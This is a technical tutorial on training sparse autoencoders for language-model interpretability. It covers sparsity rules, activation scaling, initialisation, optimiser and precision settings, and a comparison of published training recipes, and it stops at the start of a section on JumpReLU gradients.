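# Training sparse autoencoders for interpretability: choosing hyperparameters and getting reliable features

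## What a sparse autoencoder is and what has to be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes vectors from inside a larger network, usually a language model, and rewrites each one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation, train SAEs hoping that each direction stands for one concept a person could name, such as Arabic script or court references.

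The idea behind sparse autoencoders dates from at least the 1990s, when neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers were describing images and other signals with a few items from a large dictionary, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The best-known applications to language models date from autumn 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which mainly studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which analyzed a one-layer transformer.

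### One token, many concepts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token position. This vector is the SAE's input, and in Pythia-70M it has 512 entries.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a fixed direction in a model's activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. These directions, which exist in the model itself, are called features. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

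SAEs are needed because a neuron (a single entry of the vector) seldom corresponds to just one feature. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron, in a layer of 512, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and their usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then cannot all be at right angles to each other and have to share neurons. But a high-dimensional space can hold many directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine similarity (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) of the order of 1/√D, which is about 0.04 for 768 dimensions. These overlaps interfere little as long as only a few features are present at once.

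Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and superposition as unproven for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

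Still, SAEs can isolate features that individual neurons do not. One unit of the Anthropic SAE fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that unit is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The closest match the team found among the model's neurons responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

### The network and its loss

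Write x for an activation with d entries. The encoder turns it into m numbers, most of them zero:

$$z = W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}, \qquad f = \sigma(z)$$

The decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of x:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i v_i$$

W_enc is the encoder's weight matrix and b_enc is its bias, with one row and one number, respectively, for each hidden unit. The vector z holds the pre-activations. The function σ sets most of them to zero, giving the vector f. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and latent i fires when f_i is above zero. The columns v_i of the decoder matrix W_dec are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. The decoder bias b_dec is a constant vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. Each latent is a candidate for a feature of the model, and the main dispute over SAEs is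 how often these candidates are actual features.

Training adjusts these weights and biases to lower a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty S on f, weighted by the coefficient λ. Some recipes drop the penalty because their σ enforces sparsity by itself, and many add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high λ loses information about the activation, while a low λ leaves so many latents active that the result is hard to interpret.

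Three numbers describe a trained SAE at a glance. Its width is m, the number of latents, which people often quote as a multiple of d (the expansion factor). Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input. Its explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

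where x̄ is the mean activation and 𝔼 is an average over the data.

In a toy example, the activations are two-dimensional and the three latents have directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The biases are zero, the encoder's rows equal the decoder's directions, and σ keeps only the largest pre-activation. For x = (3, 4), the pre-activations are 3, 4 and 5, so the third latent fires at 5 and the reconstruction is exact, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For x = (3, −1), the pre-activations are 3, −1 and 1, so the first latent fires at 3 and the reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. Over the two inputs, L0 is 1 and the mean squared error is 0.5. Each activation is 2.5 from their mean, (3, 1.5), so the variance is 6.25 and the explained variance is 1 − 0.5/6.25 = 0.92.

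But 3v₁ + 4v₂ also reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. It uses two latents instead of one, and its coefficients sum to 7 instead of 5, so any of the usual sparsity rules favours the single latent. If the model had actually added "country" at strength 3 along the first axis and "starts with C" at strength 4 along the second, the sparser answer would misidentify the features even though its reconstruction is perfect.

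### Four sparsity rules

Most current SAEs differ in how they get from z to f. Four rules cover nearly everything that follows.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes the negative pre-activations and penalises the sum of the rest: $f_i = \max(0, z_i)$, with $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. This was the 2023 method.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input: $f_i = z_i$ if $z_i$ is among the k largest entries of z, otherwise 0. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought it to language models at scale.
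- BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest pre-activations across a batch of B inputs, so that some inputs get more than k latents and others fewer: $f_i^{(b)} = z_i^{(b)}$ if it is among the Bk largest in the batch, otherwise 0. It comes from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, who switch to one fixed threshold after training so that an input's result no longer depends on its neighbours.
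- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ_i: $f_i = z_i$ if $z_i > \theta_i$, otherwise 0, with a penalty $S(f) = \|f\|_0$ on the number of latents that fire. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of SAE in *Jumping Ahead*.

With TopK and BatchTopK, the trainer sets L0 directly. With the other two, the trainer sets λ and measures the resulting L0 afterwards. The L1 rule also needs a constraint, because halving every f_i and doubling every v_i halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the usual fix is to hold each decoder direction at length one.

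### Why the loss cannot settle the choices

The loss is a much worse guide to choosing settings for an SAE than it is in ordinary machine learning. A team training a language model can try two learning rates and keep the one that gives the lower loss on unseen text, because that loss is close to what they care about. An SAE's loss measures how well it reconstructs activations, but researchers already have the activations and want the dictionary.

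Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE that fires one latent per input could reconstruct perfectly by filling the whole space with directions, yet reveal no structure. They also consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error between SAEs of different widths, since a wider one can reconstruct more easily. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show on artificial data that when an SAE is allowed to fire too few latents, a dictionary made of exactly the right directions reconstructs less well than one that blends them, and training moves away from the right dictionary.

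Researchers who distrust the loss can't check an SAE against known answers, because no one knows the true features of a real language model. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could serve as a test loss and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate was the total information in the SAE and its codes, but runs with hundreds of active latents sometimes scored better on it than much sparser runs. They instead combined several checks: reading latents by hand, measuring how often they fire, tracking reconstruction error, and testing on toy models. Nearly three years later, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) starts from the same problem, which is why the field ranks SAEs by proxies.

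### Substitutes for the missing answers

The cleanest proxy is to use synthetic activations. The experimenter picks a set of directions, randomly chooses which are present in each sample and how strongly, and adds them up. They then train an SAE on the sums alone and compare its dictionary with the original directions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a small setup with 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, exactly five of them present in each sample. The SAE has 100 latents and a TopK rule with k = 5, so its width matches the number of directions and its L0 matches the number present in each sample.

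Real features are presumably messier than that. They occur together, some are special cases of others, and a few are common while most are rare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds these properties into a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are present in an average sample. Many of the features form trees, where a child ("golden retriever") can appear only if its parent ("dog") does. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that a real SAE is always narrower than the unknown number of features in its model. The benchmark's code scores a dictionary by pairing decoder directions one-to-one with true directions and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

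Synthetic tests are better for rejecting a method than for approving one. The synthetic data is built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. A method that passes may still fail on real activations, because they can contain structure that the synthetic data lacks.

On real models, the two most common proxies are sparse probing and automated interpretability. In sparse probing, researchers take text that people have already labelled, for instance by language or by the profession of the person described, and measure how well a simple classifier can predict the label from one or a few latents. If one latent is enough, the SAE has probably isolated the concept. Gao and colleagues did this with 61 labelled datasets and a single latent for each. They acknowledge that the test is limited by its assumption that the model's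 natural features are the ones people thought to label.

Automated interpretability needs no labels. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description, then uses that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents of one of their dictionaries, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. In a newer version, part of the standard evaluation suite SAEBench, a second language model predicts only whether the latent will fire on a given passage. Descriptions that are too broad can do well on this kind of test. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop",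 where an explanation covering every "stop" got a high score.

The scores are also somewhat noisy. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one unchanged SAE, varying only the test's random seed, and calculated how far apart two single measurements must be for the difference to be more than noise. This threshold was 0.016 for the automated interpretability score. For one-latent probing, it was 0.035 with the suite's original five datasets and 0.004 with a newer set of 113. Two variants of the same recipe can easily differ by less than the two larger thresholds.

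### The choices, in order

Someone who sits down to train an SAE has to settle roughly the following.

1. Which activations to use: the model, the layer, the place within the layer, and the text. Gao and colleagues took a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to hold many features but not yet given over to predicting the next token. Bussmann and colleagues trained on one billion tokens, Bricken and colleagues on eight billion, and the largest run by Gao and colleagues took 40 billion.
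2. How to scale the activations, what weights to start from, and what learning rate and batch size to give the optimiser.
3. Which sparsity rule to use. This also decides what else needs tuning: only k for TopK and BatchTopK, λ for the L1 penalty, and for JumpReLU λ together with the starting thresholds and a bandwidth that the gradient estimate needs.
4. How many latents should fire on each input. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k.
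5. How wide to make the dictionary. The same survey lists expansion factors of 2 to 4 for early layers, 4 to 8 for middle ones and 8 to 16 for late ones. Bricken and colleagues tried everything from 1 to 256, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million latents.
6. What to do about dead latents, the ones that stop firing during training and waste part of the dictionary.
7. How many times to repeat the run with a different seed (the number that fixes its random choices), given that two such runs can return different dictionaries.
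8. Which tests and controls the finished dictionary has to pass before anyone relies on it.

A trainer can't work through the list just once, because later choices can require revisiting earlier ones. For example, Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges varies inversely with the square root of the width, so quadrupling the dictionary size at step 5 halves the maximum learning rate at step 2.

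## Scaling the activations, initialising the weights and setting the optimiser

In January 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a training recipe that covers every step from raw activations to finished weights (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *Circuits Updates*). They offer it as a starting point for outside groups, but warn that they have not extensively ablated it (changed one choice at a time and measured the effect). A step's inclusion in the recipe is therefore not evidence that it matters.

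In order, the recipe is:

1. Shuffle the activations.
2. Multiply them all by one constant, so that their mean norm (length) is the square root of their dimension.
3. Draw the decoder's weights at random and set the encoder to a scaled transpose of the decoder.
4. Train with the Adam optimiser in batches of 32,768 activations, at a learning rate of 0.0002 that falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, and clip the gradient's norm at 1.

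The remaining choices concern sparsity and dead latents. JumpReLU uses its own gradient estimate, the sparsity penalty grows over the whole run, and the starting biases and a small extra loss keep latents firing.

### Shuffling and scaling

A language model produces activations in document order, so neighbouring vectors are often similar. A batch of 4,096 consecutive tokens might cover only a handful of documents, and its gradient would push the latents towards the topics of those documents. Shuffling the activations spreads each batch over many documents.

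A full shuffle requires storing every activation first, which takes a lot of disk space. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, and eight billion activations from a single place in the 9B model took up about 100 TiB. They shuffled in buckets of about a million activations and guessed, without checking, that a perfect shuffle would not help much. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's open training library, *dictionary_learning*, avoids the disk by sampling at random from a buffer in memory and refilling it when it is half empty.

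The scaling step multiplies every activation by the same number c:

$$x' = c\,x, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2}$$

Gemma-2-2B has activations of dimension 2,304, so the target norm is √2304 = 48. If the mean norm at the chosen layer is 120, then c = 48/120 = 0.4. After scaling, a typical entry of the vector is about 1 in size, whatever the width of the language model.

Conerly and colleagues do this so that a given sparsity coefficient λ means the same thing for different models. Suppose a trainer skips the step and leaves the norm at 120, which is 2.5 times too large. The squared error grows by 2.5² = 6.25, but an L1 penalty grows only by 2.5. Writing E and S for the error and the penalty on properly scaled activations, the loss becomes

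$$6.25\,E + 2.5\,\lambda S = 6.25\,(E + 0.4\,\lambda S)$$

So λ = 10 behaves like λ = 4, and more latents fire than the trainer intended. The mismatch is worse with a penalty on the number of active latents, because that number does not change with scale, and λ = 10 then behaves like 10/6.25 = 1.6. At a layer with a mean norm of 12, the same λ behaves like 40 under the L1 penalty and 160 under the count penalty. Such differences are realistic, since Lieberum and colleagues report that raw norms vary by multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

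TopK has no λ to distort, but scaling is still useful because the starting weights and biases and the learning rate are chosen for inputs of a certain size. Stevens's practitioner's guide, *Training SAEs*, recommends the same scaling for a different reason, so that k keeps its meaning across models. That reason is wrong, because multiplying every pre-activation by a positive constant doesn't change which k are largest.

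Recipes also scale to different targets. Lieberum and colleagues scale to a mean squared norm of 1, as do Marks and colleagues. For Gemma-2-2B, this makes the activations about 48 times smaller than under Anthropic's convention. Converting a coefficient λ from the unit convention to Anthropic's means multiplying it by 48 for an L1 penalty and by 2,304 for a count penalty. Copying λ from a paper without copying its scaling can therefore waste a training run.

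Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took each activation vector, subtracted the mean of its entries and scaled the result to length 1, so that every token counts equally. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses whitened inputs, which have the same variance in every direction.

When a single constant scales all the activations, a few very large ones can dominate the loss. These usually come from the first token of a sequence. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a study by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports first-token norms 13.72 times the ordinary norm in Gemma-2-2B and 54.84 times in Qwen2.5-3B. The Qwen figure squared is about 3,000, so in sequences of 1,024 tokens, the first tokens would make up a thousandth of the data but about three quarters of the total squared norm. Including them would raise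 the plain mean norm by only 5% but nearly double the root mean square norm, which would roughly halve the constant c for anyone scaling to a mean squared norm of 1. The Goodfire runs left out the first position, and Lieberum and colleagues left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence. This filtering has to be done before calculating c.

After training, Lieberum and colleagues fold the constant into the SAE so that users can feed it raw activations. In the example above, that means dividing the biases and thresholds by 0.4.

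### Starting weights

Conerly and colleagues draw each decoder entry uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which for Gemma-2-2B is about ±0.021. Such an entry has a variance of 1/(3d), so a column of d entries has a length of about √(1/3), or 0.58. The encoder then starts as

$$W_{enc} = \frac{d}{m}\,W_{dec}^{\top}$$

where m is the number of latents. Because of the transpose, each latent responds most strongly to inputs that point along the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Its contribution is roughly right from the first step. With an unrelated encoder and decoder, a latent that fires would add a random vector, and training would have to discover the match.

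Gao and colleagues found that initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder substantially lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 small, with about 131,000 latents and k = 32. Training can then change the two matrices independently.

The recipe includes no explanation of the factor d/m, but its purpose may be to stop the first reconstruction from growing sharply with the size of the dictionary. If every latent passed on its pre-activation unchanged, an unscaled transpose would produce a first reconstruction about m/(3d) times the size of the input, which is 4.7 times for 32,768 latents and 152 times for a million. With the factor, it would be a third of the input at any width. The actual size depends on how many latents fire. It may not matter much, because Gao and colleagues used another formula to match the size of the first reconstruction to the input and found no effect once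 the encoder was initialised as the transpose.

Recipes also differ in how they set the lengths of the decoder columns. Lieberum and colleagues start the columns at length 1, and the Goodfire runs start them at 0.1. Lieberum and colleagues also reset the columns to length 1 after every update, as do Gao and colleagues. Before each update, both groups remove the part of the gradient that points along the column. That part could only change the length, which the reset would undo, but it would still distort the optimiser's running averages. Conerly and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiply each latent's activation by its column's length inside the penalty, so that the SAE cannot lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening columns. At the end, they rescale the columns to length 1 without changing the SAE's output.

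Stevens describes a suggestion from Anthropic to start each latent as a blend of 80% real activation, with the mean removed, and 20% random vector, instead of a purely random direction. Activations cluster in some directions and rarely fall in others, so this starts the latents close to the data.

### The optimiser

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight w, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, the update is

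$$\mu \leftarrow \beta_1 \mu + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad \nu \leftarrow \beta_2 \nu + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\nu} + \epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate. Dividing by √ν makes the step about η in size, whatever the gradients' overall scale. Anthropic uses β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so the averages cover roughly the last ten and the last thousand steps. It uses no weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). Lieberum and colleagues set β₁ to 0, which removes the averaging of the gradient. Gao and colleagues tuned both values and found no major benefit.

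The small constant ε prevents division by zero, but when training SAEs, gradients averaged over a large batch can be so small that ε outweighs √ν and the weights hardly move. Gao and colleagues used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and smaller values for some of their largest runs. They found that the exact value didn't matter once it was small enough.

Lowering the learning rate during training lets the weights settle after the larger early steps have made most of the progress. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules, but none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge, and they kept their learning rate constant.

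Many recipes also warm up the learning rate, raising it gradually at the start of training. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, which introduced an early version of Marks and colleagues' library, reports that without a brief warm-up, Adam killed too many latents in the first few steps, before its running averages had calibrated. The common choice of 1,000 warm-up steps happens to match the averaging window for Adam's squared gradients.

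Gradient clipping scales any gradient with a norm above 1 down to a norm of 1, so that one unusual batch cannot change the weights too much. Gao and colleagues needed clipping to keep their GPT-4 SAEs from diverging at higher learning rates, but did not use it on GPT-2 small. Stevens clips at 1 and reports no problems. Whether 1 is a suitable limit depends on how the activations are scaled. If they are 2.5 times too large, the squared error's gradients with respect to the weights are 6.25 times too large, and clipping affects many more batches.

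The Muon optimiser may be an alternative to Adam. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that Muon sometimes converged up to five times faster, though on a different kind of autoencoder.

### Where the published recipes disagree

Several other recipes offer a comparison with Anthropic's. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, reused most of the first suite's settings for the Gemma 3 models. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to another open library, includes a sample run on a tiny model. *Aligned Training* (2026) follows the protocol of the evaluation suite *SAEBench* (2025), but with only 50 million tokens. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses the largest batches of these, at about a million tokens each. A dash means that the source states no value.

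| Recipe | Learning rate | Batch size | Training tokens | Warm-up | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conerly and colleagues | 0.0002 by default | 32,768 | set by scaling laws | — | last 20% |
| Gao and colleagues | falls with width | 131,072 | up to 40 billion | none | none |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 0.00007 | 4,096 | 4 to 16 billion | 1,000 steps | — |
| McDougall and colleagues | 0.00007 | 4,096 | — | 1,000 steps | — |
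| SAELens, sample run | 0.00005 | 4,096 | 123 million | none | last 20% |
| Marks and colleagues, example | 0.001 | — | — | optional | optional |
| *Aligned Training* | 0.0003 | 2,048 | 50 million | 1,000 steps | last 20% |
| chanind-goodfire | 0.0003 | 4,096 | 500 million | — | last 20% |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, baselines | 0.0003 | 4,096 | 50 million | none | none |
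| *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* | 0.005 | 1,048,576 | 10 billion | 1,000 steps | linear |

The recipes' learning rates differ by a factor of 100 and their token counts by a factor of 800. Hardly anyone has compared different recipes' settings on the same model. The apparent consensus on a learning rate of 0.0003 is weak evidence for that value, because SAELens advises users to copy the settings of SAEs that others have uploaded.

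The existing direct tests suggest some tolerance in the choice of learning rate. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) chose 0.0003 after sweeping learning rates for a baseline SAE on a one-layer model. For baselines on two larger models, the paper divided the squared error by the mean norm and raised the rate to 0.001 and 0.00075. It reported no noticeable difference in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and did no further sweeps. Gao and colleagues found that averaging the weights over recent steps makes training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate, and they used this averaging in all their experiments.

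### Moving the learning rate and batch size with width

The open library described in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* uses the inverse-square-root rule for learning rate and width to set its default rate.

Lieberum and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00007 for every width from 16,384 to about a million latents, although the rule would change the rate eightfold over that range. Their choice is compatible with the rule, which sets an upper limit on the rate, because a rate low enough for the widest SAE is also safe for the narrowest. The narrower SAEs presumably trained more slowly as a result, but this matters less with four billion training tokens. Gao and colleagues also found that the best rate for training to convergence is about four times lower than the best rate for a fixed amount of compute, so a rate taken from a run with several billion tokens is probably too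 low for a run with 50 million.

Large batches are useful mainly because they let more chips share each step, which makes training more hardware-efficient. Conerly and colleagues believe that 32,768 is below the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps in proportion. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that different batch sizes converge to about the same loss if the other settings suit them. Under a fixed compute budget, however, batch size made a substantial difference.

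The batch size should arguably also increase with the width, because each latent fires less often when there are more of them. With 32,768 latents, 100 of them active per input and a batch of 4,096, the average latent fires 12.5 times per batch. With a million latents, it fires 0.4 times, so in most steps it gets no reconstruction gradient. A batch of 131,072 would bring it back to 12.5. Lieberum and colleagues kept 4,096 at every width, but it's unclear whether this hurt their results.

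A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which usually permits a higher learning rate. A common rule of thumb for Adam is to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Starting from 0.0003 at a batch size of 4,096, the rule gives 0.0048 for a batch of a million, close to the 0.005 in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. But it gives 0.00085 for Anthropic's batch size, four times the rate Anthropic recommends.

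A sensible way to choose the learning rate is to sweep three or four values around 0.0003 at the intended width and batch size. Reconstruction error is a reasonable guide for comparing the runs, because they all have the same width and, with TopK or BatchTopK, the same L0. The sweep is also quick. *Aligned Training* reports that a run of 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

### Numerical precision

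Memory limits how wide an SAE can be, and storing numbers at lower precision saves memory. The standard format, fp32, uses 32 bits per number. bf16 uses half as many and covers the same range, but with only two or three significant digits, and 8-bit formats are less precise still. Adam also stores two running averages for each weight, called the optimiser state, which together take twice as much memory as the weights at the same precision.

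The Goodfire study compared eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The SAEs had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. One yardstick was sparse probing on 113 labelled tasks. The other was the reconstruction error on sequence-start tokens, the very large activations that the study had left out of training. On Gemma, relative to full precision, that error was:

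- 0.99 times as large with bf16 weights, and between 0.98 and 1.05 times with 8-bit matrix multiplications
- 1.22 times as large with a 16-bit optimiser state
- 23 times as large with an 8-bit integer state, and 66 times with an 8-bit floating-point state
- 2.1 times as large with an 8-bit integer state and stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average comes out right

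Probing did not detect the damage: the 8-bit integer state lowered the probing score on Gemma by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs with different seeds. Except for the full-precision baseline, the results at 16 bits and above come from single runs. The SAEs had never seen sequence-start tokens, so testing on those tokens measures how the SAEs handle unfamiliar large inputs, which matters less to someone who always discards them.

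A second failure affects JumpReLU SAEs on ordinary text. With the same λ, the average number of active latents was 17 in full precision and 70 with an 8-bit state. The 8-bit state made the threshold updates about 13 times smaller, so the thresholds barely rose. Keeping full-precision state for the thresholds alone mostly fixed this, though in only one seed.

SAELens, by contrast, warns that SAEs often train poorly in bf16, for reasons its developers don't know. Rounding may partly explain it. In a unit vector with 2,304 entries, a typical entry is about 0.02, and bf16 numbers near that value are about 0.00012 apart. Ordinary rounding discards any update smaller than half that gap, or about 0.00006. Updates get that small as the learning rate decays towards zero, and a learning rate of 0.00007 is close to the limit from the start. Goodfire's bf16 recipe with a full-precision state avoids the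 problem by also keeping a full-precision master copy of the weights.

Most SAEs have little need for lower-precision weights or optimiser state. With 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the weights, gradients and optimiser state take only about 2.3 GiB in full precision. At 262,144 latents, bf16 weights and an 8-bit optimiser state cut the study's peak memory from 50 to 22 GiB and made each step 1.4 times faster. Trainers who need that saving should use stochastic rounding and keep the optimiser state for any thresholds in full precision.

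### Bad settings in the training curves

The first sign that the learning rate is too high is usually spikes in the loss, or a loss that starts to climb and never recovers. The standard remedy is to lower the rate or clip the gradient. Occasional spikes at a moderate rate can also come from the data, and a few unfiltered sequence-start tokens in a batch are enough to cause them.

A single invalid value (NaN, for "not a number") spreads through the weights and ruins the run. Gao and colleagues very occasionally got NaNs at large scale from the extra loss that revives dead latents. They set that loss to zero whenever it was NaN, and training continued.

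An early plateau in the loss is harder to interpret. Training may have converged, as in the Gated SAE experiments, where loss curves flattened after just over a billion tokens, earlier than the team had expected. If the loss drops sharply once the learning rate starts to decay, the rate was probably too high for the weights to settle. If many latents have died, the loss may have flattened because the dictionary is effectively much smaller than planned. SAELens logs L0, explained variance and the number of dead latents alongside the loss, which helps distinguish these cases. L0 needs monitoring even when the loss looks normal, because the training loss showed no sign of the drift in Goodfire's JumpReLU runs.

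## Choosing how sparsity is enforced

Ideally, an SAE would minimise reconstruction error plus a fixed price λ for every latent that fires:

$$\min \; \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

Gradient descent can't directly minimise a penalty on the number of active features, ‖f‖₀, because that number only changes in jumps. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves it unchanged, so the penalty's gradient is zero almost everywhere. L1 avoids this problem by penalising the size of the activations instead of their number. TopK and BatchTopK fix the number in advance, so they need no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU keeps the penalty on the number of active features and estimates its gradient.

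### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Suppose that an activation consists of a single feature with strength a, and that one latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1. If the latent fires at f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. Its derivative, −2(a − f) + λ, is zero at

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If a feature's strength a is below λ/2, the best activation is f = 0. With λ = 4, a feature of strength 5 gets an activation of 3, and any feature weaker than 2 gets an activation of 0. Every feature stronger than 2 loses exactly 2, so a feature of strength 20 loses 10% of its value and one of strength 2.5 loses 80%. This effect is called shrinkage.

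Penalizing the number of active latents gives a different result. Firing the latent adds λ to the loss and leaving it off adds a², so it should fire at full strength whenever a is above √λ. With λ = 4 the cutoff is again 2, but a strength of 5 stays at 5.

Lowering λ reduces shrinkage but allows false positives. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a latent whose pre-activation is often slightly above zero even when its feature is absent. A ReLU passes on those small values. Lowering the encoder bias removes them but lowers every genuine activation by the same amount.

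Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the set of latents that fired, then recomputing the activation values to give the best reconstruction. The values tended to increase in ReLU SAEs but showed no average increase or decrease in TopK SAEs. Recomputing them closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so the L1 penalty probably also leads to a worse dictionary or a worse choice of latents.

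Gated SAEs, an early fix, compute two numbers per latent, one for whether it fires and one for how strongly, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a Gated SAE whose two encoders share weights is a JumpReLU encoder whose thresholds are determined by its biases and a learned rescaling. Training a Gated SAE still requires an L1 penalty and an extra loss term, and SAELens now lists both Gated and plain L1 SAEs as legacy architectures.

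### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK minimises reconstruction error subject to at most k latents firing on each input. The loss does not penalise large activations, so there is no shrinkage. However, a token with little content gets as many latents as one with a lot. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably suboptimal and that a limit on the average number of active latents would be better.

TopK SAEs also overfit to k. When Gao and colleagues let trained SAEs use more latents than in training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then got much worse. Adding a second loss term that uses 4k latents, with one eighth the weight of the first, fixed this but made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

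BatchTopK instead limits the average number of active latents per input. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference from TopK through Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights set so that a constraint holds exactly. TopK in effect has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. For example, take k = 2 and a batch of two inputs, with pre-activations of 9, 7, 6 and 2 on the first and 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on the second. TopK keeps 9 and 7 on the first input and 4 and 1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall (9, 7, 6 and 4), so the first input gets three active latents and the second gets one.

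In practice, the number of active latents varies widely between inputs. In one SAE trained by Bussmann and colleagues, some inputs activated a single latent and others activated more than 80. The inputs with very few active latents were mostly tokens at the start of a sequence.

To set the fixed threshold that replaces this selection after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest activation that survives in each of several batches and average these values:

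$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\left[\min\{f_i^{(b)} : f_i^{(b)} > 0\}\right]$$

In the example, the batch would contribute a value of 4. Once θ is set, a latent fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds θ, so the result is a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent. A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee an average of k active latents per input, so it's worth measuring L0 again after the conversion.

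A shared cutoff compares raw magnitudes across all latents and inputs. *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues) calls the result an "activation lottery", in which a few latents with very large activations can crowd out weaker but more informative ones. Inputs with large norms presumably have the same advantage.

### JumpReLU and the missing gradient

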